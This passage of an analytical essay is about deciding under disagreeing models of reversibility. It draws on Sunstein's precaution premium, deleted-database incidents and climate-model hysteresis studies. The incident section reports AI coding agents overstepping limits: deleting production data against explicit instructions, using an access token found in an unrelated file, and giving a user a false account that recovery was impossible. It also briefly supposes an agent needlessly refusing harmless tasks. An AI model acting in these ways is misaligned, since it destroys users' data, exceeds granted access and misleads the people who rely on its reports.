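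The objection that every option closes something off works against a default that sorts actions into reversible and irreversible and always picks from the first group. It is much weaker against a default that compares how hard the effects of each action would be to repair. However, world models can disagree about that too, as they did for the water in Armstrong's bucket.

### Paying to keep an option open

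In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes a more limited alternative to strong precaution, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this rule, when regulators do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this as "paying a premium to freeze the status quo" while new information comes in. Judge Richard Posner had made a similar case for modest emission cuts, which could make it cheaper to slow global warming later.

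Sunstein offers no formula for the premium. In the government equipment example, the premium is the money the government expects to waste by acting early, $(1-p)K$. The government should pay no more than the expected lasting damage, $pD$. With $p = 0.4$ and $K = 10$, the premium is 6.

This principle can determine what to do even when the models disagree about the size of the lasting damage. If every plausible model puts $D$ between 20 and 100, avoiding the damage is worth between 8 and 40. That is more than the premium of 6, so acting now is the better choice in every model.

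The answer is less secure if the precaution could itself cause a grave loss. Suppose the replacement for coal has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs 200. This adds 10 to the expected cost of using it, now or later. Acting now then costs 20, while waiting costs 16 if $D$ is 20 and 48 if $D$ is 100. Models that put $D$ below 30 now favour waiting, and models that put it above 30 favour acting now. The models would also have to agree that useful information will arrive while the option is still open.

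The cost of reversal depends partly on who pays it. Sunstein expects future generations to be richer and to know more, so they may be better able to deal with the damage. This supports delay, unless waiting also leaves them with fewer choices. The premium may also fall mostly on those who can least afford it, such as poor countries facing aggressive limits on emissions.

Cost does not fully measure some losses. Sunstein's second conception of irreversible harm covers unique things, such as a species or a wild river, for which an artificial watercourse would be a poor substitute. People still make trade-offs over such things, and being unique does not make a species infinitely valuable. Sunstein concedes that this conception does not lead to any particular version of the principle, and there may be unique things to lose on both sides. Two models can therefore agree on every physical effect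 and still disagree about which loss is grave.

### Doing nothing as one of the options

Bewley's rule is to keep the status quo unless every model favours a change, and Sunstein's principle supports paying to preserve it. But doing nothing also has consequences, and models can disagree about whether those consequences are reversible.

In a model that covers only the customer database, leaving the records alone for another night has a chance of return of 1, because nothing in the database changes. That makes waiting more reversible than moving or merging the records. But a model might also include the customers, some of whom will close their accounts after a second wrong bill. If the company has a 0.6 chance of winning them all back, waiting has a 0.6 chance of return. Merging the records tonight is then more reversible, since the chance of return for merging was 0.90 in model 1 and 0.85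 in model 2.

Starting a project can be harder to reverse than its physical effects suggest. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study environmental effects before they act, and courts have had to decide whether to halt projects that began without a proper study. Sunstein discusses a 1989 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, who argued that halting them is often appropriate. Officials are less likely to abandon a nearly complete project than one that has just begun, and Breyer suggested that people may have an "instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". An engineer's model of a half-built road might include a good plan for restoring the land, but a model that includes the officials might give that plan almost no chance, because nobody would order it. But Sunstein would not have courts halt every such project, because a halt can also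 do serious harm.

Keeping a decision easy to reverse can also rule out results that depend on commitment. Sunstein calls the benefit of giving up flexibility "precommitment value" and mentions Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. There is some evidence of a similar effect in climate policy. *Climate Investment Irreversibility* (Ceccarelli, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that firms generally respond to carbon pricing with relatively reversible investments, such as changing which products they buy. When the pricing is more stringent or the political environment more stable, firms make more investments that are hard to reverse, such as joint ventures and research collaborations. A government that keeps its carbon price easy to repeal may therefore get fewer of these long-term projects, and a model that leaves out how firms respond will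 understate what is lost by staying flexible.

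## How deleted databases tested beliefs about recovery

Whether an agent should follow the unanimity rule depends partly on which way its models tend to be wrong. If they mostly leave out permanent losses, it makes sense to let one pessimistic model block an action. But models can also leave out a means of recovery, such as a backup the agent doesn't know about. This is hidden recoverability, the counterpart of hidden irreversibility. If it is common, the unanimity rule will often forbid actions that the agent could have undone.

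Deleted databases offer a partial test of beliefs about recovery, because the people affected often announce what they think they have lost, and then somebody tries to get it back. The public messages from two incidents are detailed enough to show what each party expected and when.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs a service on which people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it for a project that held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), the agent ran a database command anyway and wiped the records. Lemkin announced the deletion on 18 July.

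The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. Both statements were wrong. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin soon posted that the rollback had worked.

The Stack found that Replit's public introductory documentation already correctly said that a rollback returns a project to an earlier checkpoint, including any database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents and promised to make it search them in future. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim instead of relying on it.

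The agent's mistake about recovery did little harm because Lemkin could check it by trying the rollback. If the data matters 100 times as much as the trouble of an attempt, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 1 per cent, so a user should try even after a fairly reliable source has called recovery impossible. A rollback discards everything that has changed since the checkpoint, but a user can reduce that loss by copying the current state first.

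### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the agent tried to fix a problem with its credentials by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database, with the live records of PocketOS's customers, and the deletion took nine seconds.

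Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. The explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, since a language model composes such explanations afterwards.

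Everyone then became too pessimistic about recovery. The agent described deleting a database volume as the most irreversible action possible. Railway's *Backups* documentation page contains the sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", and Crane concluded that the newest usable copy was three months old. PocketOS resumed work with that copy. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. He suggested that either the answer was no or Railway had no recovery method and was trying to build one.

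In fact, Railway had the data, and Crane announced its recovery on Sunday, two days after the deletion. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team had restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, explains why nobody outside the company had expected the recovery. Railway keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at a separate site in case of events such as fire or hardware failure. The deletion had also made the customer's own backups look unavailable on screen. Abdelwahab and Cooper mention both kinds of backup but don't specify which the engineers used. The sentence in the documentation was wrong in this case if they used the customer's own backups, but if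 they used the disaster backups, it was true of the customer's backups and only left out the others.

| When | Who | Belief or statement | What turned out to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, before the deletion | Replit, in its documentation | A rollback includes database changes | It did |
| July 2025, after the deletion | Replit's agent | A rollback cannot restore the database | It restored the database |
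| 24 April 2026, before the deletion | The coding agent, by its own later account | The deletion will affect only staging | It removed the production database |
| 24 April 2026, before the deletion | Crane | The token is for managing domains | It could delete any volume |
| 25 April 2026 | Crane | The newest usable copy is three months old | Railway had copies of the recent data |
| 25 April 2026 | Railway, according to Crane | Recovery may or may not be possible | Railway restored the data the next day |

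Abdelwahab also writes that a deletion sent through Railway's programming interface used to take effect immediately, "with no way to undo it", while the same deletion on the company's website had a 48-hour delay. The quote is consistent with the recovery if it means the customer couldn't undo the deletion. In Waghmare and Sufi's classes, the deletion belonged in R3, where recovery takes another person, rather than R4, where recovery is impossible. Two models can therefore disagree about whether an action is reversible because one includes what the provider's engineers can do and the other includes only what the customer can do.

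Counting on those engineers would still have been risky. Crane wrote that he had contacted Railway publicly within ten minutes, but the recovery came only two days later, after a post that drew millions of views. A customer with less publicity might have waited longer. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface and to the backups.

### What the restored data did not bring back

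Railway restored the database on a Sunday, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), but this could not undo the disruption of the day before. On Saturday morning, people had arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their reservations. Crane spent that day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

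$R_m(a)$ is the chance of getting back within $K$ steps, so whether the PocketOS deletion was reversible depends on the time limit. It was reversible within three days but not within one. A rental company with customers at the counter would have chosen a limit of minutes.

Restoring a database can also create new work. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS ran on the three-month-old copy until the recovery. If the rental companies entered new bookings in that copy, somebody would have had to merge them with the recovered records. Replacing the copy with Friday's database would have erased the new bookings, just as restoring a whole file erased the colleague's edits in Waghmare and Sufi's experiment.

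In the Replit case, the data came back sooner, but Masad offered Lemkin a refund for the trouble, NDTV reported. Replit also began separating development databases from production ones. According to SaaStr, the agent can work only on the development side by default. That change reduces the chance of a deletion, whereas Railway's delay gives people time to reverse one.

### Two deletions in autumn 2026

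Two later incidents first looked like cases of permanent loss, but only one of them involved a recovery that failed.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, used Anthropic's Claude for a task that involved renumbering pages. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. The files later turned up in Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. The incident therefore counts as a recovery, although the headline mentions only the deletion.

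The other case is the second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, which the broadcaster TV4 had planned to launch on 22 November. In mid-October the newspaper Aftonbladet cited sources who said an AI agent on the production company's server had deleted the finished edit. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the sources' claims that many hundreds of days of work were lost and that nobody could recreate the project. At that point TV4 had confirmed only a technical breakdown.

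Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4 then investigated and attributed the deletion to human error, with no AI involved. TV4 also found that a backup had failed. Some doubt about the cause remains, because Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous and TV4 has its own reputation to protect. The cause doesn't affect whether anyone could recover the edit, and both accounts agree that it is gone. The launch has moved to 2027.

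The failed backup is probably a case of hidden irreversibility, since companies normally expect their backups to work. How much the show's makers lost depends on the same-state relation. The raw footage survived, and TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said this made the deletion "no problem" apart from the lost time. If any finished series will do, the makers can recover the loss by editing everything again. The original edit is lost for good, because editors working from the same footage will not make every cut in the same place.

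### Which way the errors ran

Beliefs about recovery were too optimistic before the deletions and too pessimistic afterward. Beforehand, the coding agent guessed that only staging was at risk, Crane "thought we were protected", as he told ABC News, and the makers of the television series presumably trusted their backup. Afterward, Replit's agent ruled out a rollback that worked, and Crane gave up on three months of records that Railway still had.

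A reversibility default relies on the beliefs an agent has before it acts. Cases like these can only reveal errors that made an action look safer than it was, so they support the unanimity rule less than they seem to. An agent that wrongly believes a deletion is permanent leaves the data alone, and there is no incident to report. It might refuse a thousand harmless clean-up tasks for this reason without anyone finding out that it could have undone them all.

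Selection also explains the pessimistic errors after the deletions. People publicise a deletion when they think it is serious, and one that they expect to reverse and do reverse is not news. Once someone has announced a permanent loss, only a recovery can prove them wrong. So although three of the four cases ended in recovery, they do not show that most deletions are recoverable or that people usually underestimate their chances.

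Incident records can introduce the opposite bias by preserving the first version of a story. The AI Incident Database reproduces The Register's article reporting Lemkin's successful rollback, but its title for the incident ends "Leading to Loss of Production Data". On 24 July 2025, days after the recovery, Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* still described a deletion "without warning or rollback". The AI-generated summary in OECD's entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss" beside the 30-hour outage. Neither loss was permanent, so a count of permanent losses based on these descriptions would be too high by two.

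The cases don't directly test the unanimity rule either, because both agents broke a simpler rule. Lemkin had forbidden all changes, and PocketOS's agent had been told not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The unanimity rule might have stopped the PocketOS deletion if the agent had considered a model in which staging and production shared the volume. Without such a model, the rule would have allowed the deletion, as happens whenever the true model is missing. Crane argues that instructions to an AI model are only advice, and that providers should enforce limits in their own systems. Railway's 48-hour delay is one such limit. It protects the data whatever the agent predicts.

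The case for the unanimity rule also assumes that an agent can correct the mistake of treating a reversible action as permanent. That assumption is weaker after the action, because the chance to undo it may expire. Suppose a provider waits 48 hours before erasing deleted volumes, and a customer who deletes one by accident assumes the data is gone and asks for help only on the third day. The provider could have restored the data during the first two days but may no longer be able to. An agent should therefore be as cautious about claiming that an action is permanent after taking it as about claiming that it is reversible beforehand.

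### A record that would settle the question

To find out whether predictions of recovery are too optimistic or too pessimistic, someone would have to record them before knowing the results. For each proposed action, the record would include the chance of recovery under each plausible model, the recovery plan, who has the authority to carry it out, the time allowed and what would count as recovery. It would have to include actions the agent rejected as well as those it took. Engineers could then perform a random sample of both on copies of the data, try to reverse them and record the results.

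Suppose they did this for 1,000 actions, using the model that the agent trusts most, and found the following (invented) numbers:

| Prediction | Engineers could undo it | Engineers could not undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 940 | 10 |
| Permanent | 30 | 20 |

The model made 30 pessimistic errors and 10 optimistic ones, but the optimistic errors may matter more. If each optimistic error causes a permanent loss of 100 and each pessimistic error makes the agent needlessly avoid an action worth 1, the losses total 1,000 from the optimistic errors and 30 from the pessimistic ones. Judging the unanimity rule therefore requires knowing the size of the losses as well as the direction of the errors.

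The record would also have to show whether the other plausible models disagreed in the right places. Suppose that requiring their agreement would block 4 of the 10 permanent losses, along with 200 of the 940 actions that the engineers could undo. If $L$ is the cost of a permanent loss and $B$ is the benefit of a harmless action, the unanimity rule is worth adopting only if

$$4L > 200B,$$

that is, if a permanent loss costs more than 50 times what a typical action gains.

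Engineers would need about 3,000 successful recoveries in a row to be 95 per cent confident that recovery fails less than once in a thousand attempts. Four news stories are far too few, but cloud providers may already have much of the data. A provider that delays deletions by 48 hours can count the deletions its customers cancel in that time as near misses. It can also count how many customers ask for help after the deadline and how many of those requests end in recovery. These counts would still leave out the deletions that agents wrongly avoided, which only tests on copies of databases could reveal.

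## Whether better models come to agree: Arctic sea ice and Atlantic circulation

Climate scientists can't experiment on a copy of the Arctic Ocean the way engineers can test a recovery plan on a copy of a database, so they use models. They push a simulated climate away from its present state, remove the push, and see what recovers. They have used this method to study whether Arctic sea ice would return after melting, and whether the Atlantic's main system of currents would recover after weakening. If disagreement about reversibility were only temporary ignorance, better models should remove it. Better models have mostly removed the disagreement about sea ice, but not the disagreement about the Atlantic currents.

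### A different way back

A system shows hysteresis if, when the conditions that changed it are reversed, it returns by a different path. A standard example is the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), which carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far North Atlantic the water cools, sinks and flows south at depth. The flow is about 17 million cubic metres per second, or 17 sverdrups (Sv). Fresh water from rain or melting ice makes the surface water lighter and hinders the sinking, so scientists test the circulation by adding fresh water to a model's Atlantic.

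As more fresh water is added, the current weakens gradually and then suddenly collapses to a much weaker state. If the fresh water then decreases, the current stays weak well below the level that caused the collapse, and recovers suddenly only when much less fresh water is coming in. *Multi-Stability of the Present-Day Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Dijkstra, van Westen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with CESM, a detailed global climate model, in which the current collapsed at about 0.5 Sv of added fresh water and recovered at about 0.1 Sv. At 0.3 Sv it could be strong or weak, depending on whether it had already collapsed.

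The explanation goes back to a 1961 model by Henry Stommel with only two boxes of water, one polar and one equatorial. The difference in temperature drives the flow and the difference in salinity opposes it. In simplified units, the flow is $q = 1 - s$, where $s$ is the salinity difference. The flow removes fresh water from the polar box at a rate $|q|s$, which must balance the inflow of fresh water $f$. For a flow in the normal direction, this gives

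$$f = q(1-q).$$

The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/4, at $q = 1/2$. As $f$ rises from 0 to 1/4, the flow therefore weakens from 1 to 1/2. Beyond that point, no normal flow can remove the fresh water fast enough, and the current switches to a weak flow in the opposite direction. That reversed flow can persist at any positive $f$, so the fresh water has to fall to zero before the normal flow returns. At $f = 0.16$, for example, the flow can settle at 0.8 or at about $-0.14$. The cause is a feedback in which a weaker current brings less salt north, so the polar water becomes fresher and the current weakens further.

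A climate is bistable if it allows both a strong and a weak current under the same conditions, and monostable if it allows only one. In a monostable climate, the current eventually recovers from any temporary disturbance.

### How the sea-ice models came to agree

Arctic sea ice also has a feedback, because ice reflects sunlight and open water absorbs it, so melting leads to more warming and more melting. In *Nonlinear threshold behavior during the loss of Arctic sea ice*, Eisenman and Wettlaufer (2009) used a simple model to ask whether this creates a point of no return. They thought one unlikely as the Arctic moves from year-round ice to ice-free summers, because other effects of the ice stabilise it. But they found that in a still warmer climate, with ice only in winter, the remaining ice might well disappear suddenly at a critical threshold.

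Two groups then tested comprehensive models, which simulate the atmosphere and ocean of the whole globe. Tietsche, Notz and colleagues (2011), in *Recovery mechanisms of Arctic summer sea ice*, removed all the Arctic ice at the start of summer in selected years of a simulated 21st century. The ice typically recovered within two years to the extent it would have had anyway, which was gradually shrinking as the climate warmed. Physics Today's *Recovery mechanism for arctic ice* explains that without ice to insulate the water, the sea warms the winter air, which radiates more heat to space and receives less from further south. The experiment therefore shows that a sudden loss of ice would not sustain itself, but not that the effect of warming can be undone.

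In *The reversibility of sea ice loss in a state-of-the-art climate model*, Armour, Eisenman and colleagues (2011) raised carbon dioxide until the Arctic had no ice at any time of year, then lowered it until the original ice cover returned. They found no hysteresis beyond natural variability in summer or winter ice at either pole.

At this point the simple and comprehensive models disagreed, and nobody had shown why. In *How Climate Model Complexity Influences Sea Ice Stability*, Wagner and Eisenman (2015) found the reason by combining two older types of model into one that was still simple.

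| Type of model | Heat moves between latitudes | Seasons | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single column | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly average by latitude | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wagner and Eisenman's | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comprehensive | Yes | Yes | Typically no |

Single-column models leave out the spread of heat from open water to colder latitudes, and models of yearly averages leave out the dark winter, when the ocean can lose its summer heat. Wagner and Eisenman's model includes both processes, and removing either one turns it into one of these older types. With both at realistic strength, they found that the ice retreated fairly steadily during warming and came back along the same path during cooling.

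This is better evidence than agreement among the comprehensive models alone, which might have come from a shared mistake. Wagner and Eisenman identified processes that the real Arctic has and each of the older models lacks. The question is less settled for winter ice. Hankel and Tziperman (2023) note that a threshold for winter ice reappears in a column model with more realistic atmospheric feedbacks, and that the results from comprehensive models are less clear. Some comprehensive models lose their last winter ice abruptly, although an abrupt loss can still be reversible.

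### One curve, eleven positions

The first large comparison of Atlantic hysteresis covered 11 models of intermediate complexity, which are simple enough for a typical run to cover 20,000 simulated years. Rahmstorf, Crucifix and colleagues (2005), in *Thermohaline circulation hysteresis*, increased the fresh water entering each model's Atlantic by only 0.05 Sv per thousand years, so that the current had time to adjust, and then reversed the change.

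All 11 models showed hysteresis, but they differed on where today's climate lies on the curve. It was bistable in seven and monostable in four. The extra fresh water needed to shut down the Atlantic circulation ranged from less than 0.1 Sv to more than 0.5 Sv. Greenland's ice sheet would supply an average of about 0.1 Sv if it melted completely over a thousand years, which could be enough in the most sensitive model but far too little in the least sensitive.

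Rahmstorf and colleagues thought it highly likely that comprehensive models would show hysteresis too, but running them for long enough was impractical. *Asymmetry of AMOC Hysteresis in a State-of-the-Art Global Climate Model* (2023) reported that researchers had still tested such models only with large, rapid additions of fresh water.

Jackson, Alastrué de Asenjo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding AMOC stability*, ran a faster test of this kind on eight comprehensive models. They added 0.3 Sv of fresh water across the North Atlantic and Arctic, stopped after a set time, and checked whether the current recovered. In this table, "stayed weak" means the current remained weak for at least a century after the fresh water stopped.

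| Fresh water stopped after | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 years | The current recovered in every model |
| 50 years | It stayed weak in two models, and two others were unclear |
| 70 years | It stayed weak in a third model |
| 100 years | It stayed weak in a fourth model |

The current recovered in the other four models. Jackson and colleagues found that the two groups differed in how far the current had weakened. Where it fell below 5 Sv at 45° north, it did not recover. The seas north-east of the Atlantic were then colder, fresher and icier, so the surface water was less likely to sink. The groups were not separated by any of the usual explanations, such as the choice of ocean model, its resolution, its treatment of mixing or the strength of its salt feedback. The finding leaves open why the current weakens so much further in some models than in others.

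### Why the cause of the weakening matters

In an older version of one of the models in which the current stayed weak, the current did not recover once fresh water had weakened it below 8 Sv. When Jackson and colleagues instead weakened it to 4 Sv in that version by raising carbon dioxide, it recovered after they reversed the rise. The strength of the current is therefore not enough to show whether it will recover, which also depends on the simulated ocean's temperature, salinity and ice.

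Models agree more closely about the Atlantic current's recovery when carbon dioxide caused the weakening. In one comparison of eight models, researchers raised carbon dioxide by 1 per cent a year for 140 years, to four times its pre-industrial level, lowered it at the same rate, and then held it steady for at least 50 years. Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues (2025) report in *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* that the current fully recovered in seven of the models.

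That comparison left out most of the meltwater from Greenland, so Mehling and colleagues added it to the EC-Earth3 model under a very-high-emissions scenario. The meltwater reached 0.09 Sv by 2100 and more than 0.3 Sv by 2300. By 2300 the current had fallen from 17 Sv to about 3.5 Sv, compared with 7.5 Sv in a run without the extra meltwater. In other runs, carbon dioxide began falling in the year 2250 and eventually returned to its 2015 level. The current recovered to around 20 Sv, and the earlier meltwater delayed the recovery by only 25 years on average.

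Here, 0.3 Sv may have done so much less lasting damage because extreme warming takes the Atlantic out of its bistable range, or because a warmer ocean responds less to fresh water. Mehling and colleagues point out that a lot of meltwater with only moderate warming might then be more dangerous. They had to stop the extra meltwater when carbon dioxide began to fall, because they had no matching simulation of the ice sheet. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the meltwater flowing in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland Ice Sheet melt*, and the current still recovered.

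The Atlantic circulation's response also depends on how fast conditions change. *Multistability and Intermediate Tipping of the Atlantic Ocean Circulation* (2023) finds up to nine stable states under the same conditions in one ocean model, and the current's path through them to collapse depends on how fast the meltwater increases. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) finds that a strong current can exist in very warm climates, but that its response depends on how fast the climate warms. In the box model of *Physics of an AMOC Overshoot in a Box Model* (2025), however, quickly crossing the threshold by a small amount can prevent a collapse, because the sudden freshening leads other currents to bring more salt north in time.

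### Too stable or too unstable

Dijkstra and colleagues review the evidence and conclude that today's circulation is bistable. Part of their evidence is that the current carries about 0.15 ± 0.09 Sv of fresh water out of the Atlantic at its southern edge, according to measurements. If the current weakened, more of that fresh water would stay behind and weaken it further. In many comprehensive models, the current carries fresh water in instead, partly because too much rain falls on the simulated Indian Ocean. In a simpler ocean model, this error shifts the bistable range so that it takes more fresh water to make the current collapse. The circulation may therefore be wrongly stable in the models where it recovers.

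Evidence against this argument comes from Jackson and colleagues' experiment, in which the direction of the freshwater flow did not predict which models recovered. Dijkstra and colleagues reply that the direction is a reliable guide only when conditions change slowly. EC-Earth3 has the correct direction and its current recovers, though its freshwater flow, at 0.014 Sv, is much weaker than the measured one.

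Other results raise the opposite worry, that models make the circulation too unstable. *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks, 2026) discusses simulations extended to 2300, in which the deep part of the circulation shut down in at least one model under every emissions scenario, and in every model under the highest. Yet direct measurements show no clear long-term decline, and some of these models respond too strongly to greenhouse gases. Sybren Drijfhout also co-wrote the review that finds the real circulation bistable, so these are not two opposed camps. *Conservation Constraints and Distributed Advective Memory in a Reduced Model* (2026) notes that the question "remains contested" and cites work on 34 models in which winds over the Southern Ocean kept a weakened circulation going under extreme conditions, making a complete collapse unlikely this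 century.

Twenty years of better models have helped scientists understand more about how the current could collapse or recover, but the models' answers have not converged. Scientists now know that the answer depends on what weakened the current, how quickly and for how long, though not in which direction the models are wrong.

### What returns, and how long it takes

Some of the disagreement would remain even with a perfect model, because it is about how long people are prepared to wait. After Mehling and colleagues stopped the meltwater but kept carbon dioxide high, the current at 40° north was 2.7 Sv weaker than in the run without extra meltwater. After 200 years, the difference had shrunk to 0.7 Sv. If it shrank by the same proportion each year, it halved about once a century, so someone who allowed 50 years would have seen less than a third of the gap close.

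At the other extreme, Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks do not know whether the weak state in their simulations is permanent, but they call the question "somewhat academic" because that state can last for many centuries. A recovery after 500 years would come too late for anyone alive when the current weakened. In these models, the deep mixing that supplies the sinking water collapses within 20 to 30 years, while the current takes 50 to 100 years to shut down, so a person who judged the damage by the strength of the current would notice it decades late.

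Whether a change counts as reversible also depends on which part of the climate people want to restore. CMIP (2026), the project that coordinates climate model comparisons, describes simulations with a version of EC-Earth3 that warm the world by up to 10°C, hold the temperature steady and then cool it. In these runs, Guo and colleagues found that the Atlantic current recovered, but Greenland kept losing ice while temperatures were steady, and cooling only slowed the loss. Sea level therefore keeps rising long after the temperature starts to fall.

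Returning the global average temperature to an earlier level does not restore each region's climate either. *The reversibility of local and regional temperature extremes in CDRMIP* compares eight models at the same level of global warming, first with positive and then with negative carbon dioxide emissions. In many regions, the frequency of extreme temperatures differs between the two cases, and the pattern varies considerably between models. A July 2026 study, summarised in ICCI's *AMOC Weakening and Permafrost Thaw During Overshoot of the 1.5°C Paris Limit* (2026), finds that even temporarily exceeding a warming target raises the risk of long-lasting changes to permafrost and the Atlantic circulation.

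So a temporary overshoot may be reversible for someone who counts only global temperature but permanent for someone who owns a house on the coast. As with the record numbers in the customer database, this is a disagreement about which differences count, and more research on the ocean will not settle it. The name of a quantity also doesn't always capture what people care about. The deep circulation can shut down and leave a shallow current that still measures several sverdrups but brings no heat to the far north, so the effect on Europe's climate is the same as if the whole circulation had stopped.

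### Turning the models into a decision

An agent that weighs models by probability needs to estimate how likely the current would be to recover. The simplest way is to count the models in which it recovers, but that count depends on the experiment.

| Experiment | Models in which the current recovers |
|---|---|
| Long but temporary change in fresh water, from today's climate (2005) | 4 of 11 |
| 0.3 Sv of fresh water for up to 100 years (2023) | 4 of 8 |
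| Carbon dioxide quadrupled and then brought back down | 7 of 8 |

These shares are 36, 50 and 88 per cent. An agent considering the earlier project, which was worth starting only if there was at least a 70 per cent chance of being able to undo it, would go ahead based on the last figure but wait based on either of the others. Averaging the three would make no sense, because they measure different things. The models are also not independent, because six modelling centres supplied the eight models in the 2023 experiment and most of those models share the same ocean component. The sea-ice case suggests it would be better to give a model less weight when someone can show that it lacks a process that changes the result.

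The unanimity rule also needs such reasons. Before 2015, an agent that took the single-column models seriously had to treat the loss of winter sea ice as permanent. Wagner and Eisenman gave it grounds to drop those models. Nobody has yet given similar grounds for dropping the four models in which the Atlantic current stays weak, so an agent that dropped them would be choosing the answer it preferred.

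The rule still allows small or short disturbances here. All eight models recovered after 20 years of added fresh water, and none showed hysteresis after a more realistic 0.1 Sv around Greenland. The rule does not allow 50 years at 0.3 Sv. This guidance is useful if at least one of the eight models is right about recovery, but their agreement offers no protection if too much simulated rain makes all of them too stable.

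### What would settle the Atlantic case

Wagner and Eisenman found a process that turns one group of sea ice models into the other, but nobody has yet found one for the Atlantic models. To look for one, Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks propose first comparing the simulated layers of salt and temperature in the regions where surface water sinks with measurements from the early 21st century. Surface water has to become dense enough in winter to sink, so a model that starts with surface water that is too light will stop the sinking too early. They would then check whether the salt feedbacks are stronger in models where the circulation collapses than in models where it does not, and which group is closer to the real ocean. Finer models could show whether eddies, which most current models are too coarse to simulate, change the routes by which salt and fresh water reach the sinking regions.

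A shared set of experiments would help separate real differences between models from differences in how scientists tested them. The Tipping Point Modelling Intercomparison Project has begun one. Its *First steps towards the realisation of the Tipping Point Modelling Intercomparison Project* reports that the first comparisons were under way by April 2026, but the ocean results were still to come. Most of the project's experiments so far use coarse models. Runs that start with the Atlantic circulation already weak and continue for many centuries would be especially useful, because 100 years is too short to tell a permanent change from a slow recovery.

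Observations can show whether the current is weakening, but not whether it would recover from a collapse unless one happens. Even detecting a trend probably takes 30 to 70 years of continuous measurements. The main record, at 26° north, began in 2004, so it will reach 30 years in 2034 and 70 in 2074. Greenhouse gases will keep building up in the meantime, so the answer may come too late to act on, whereas the earlier case for waiting assumed that information would arrive in time.
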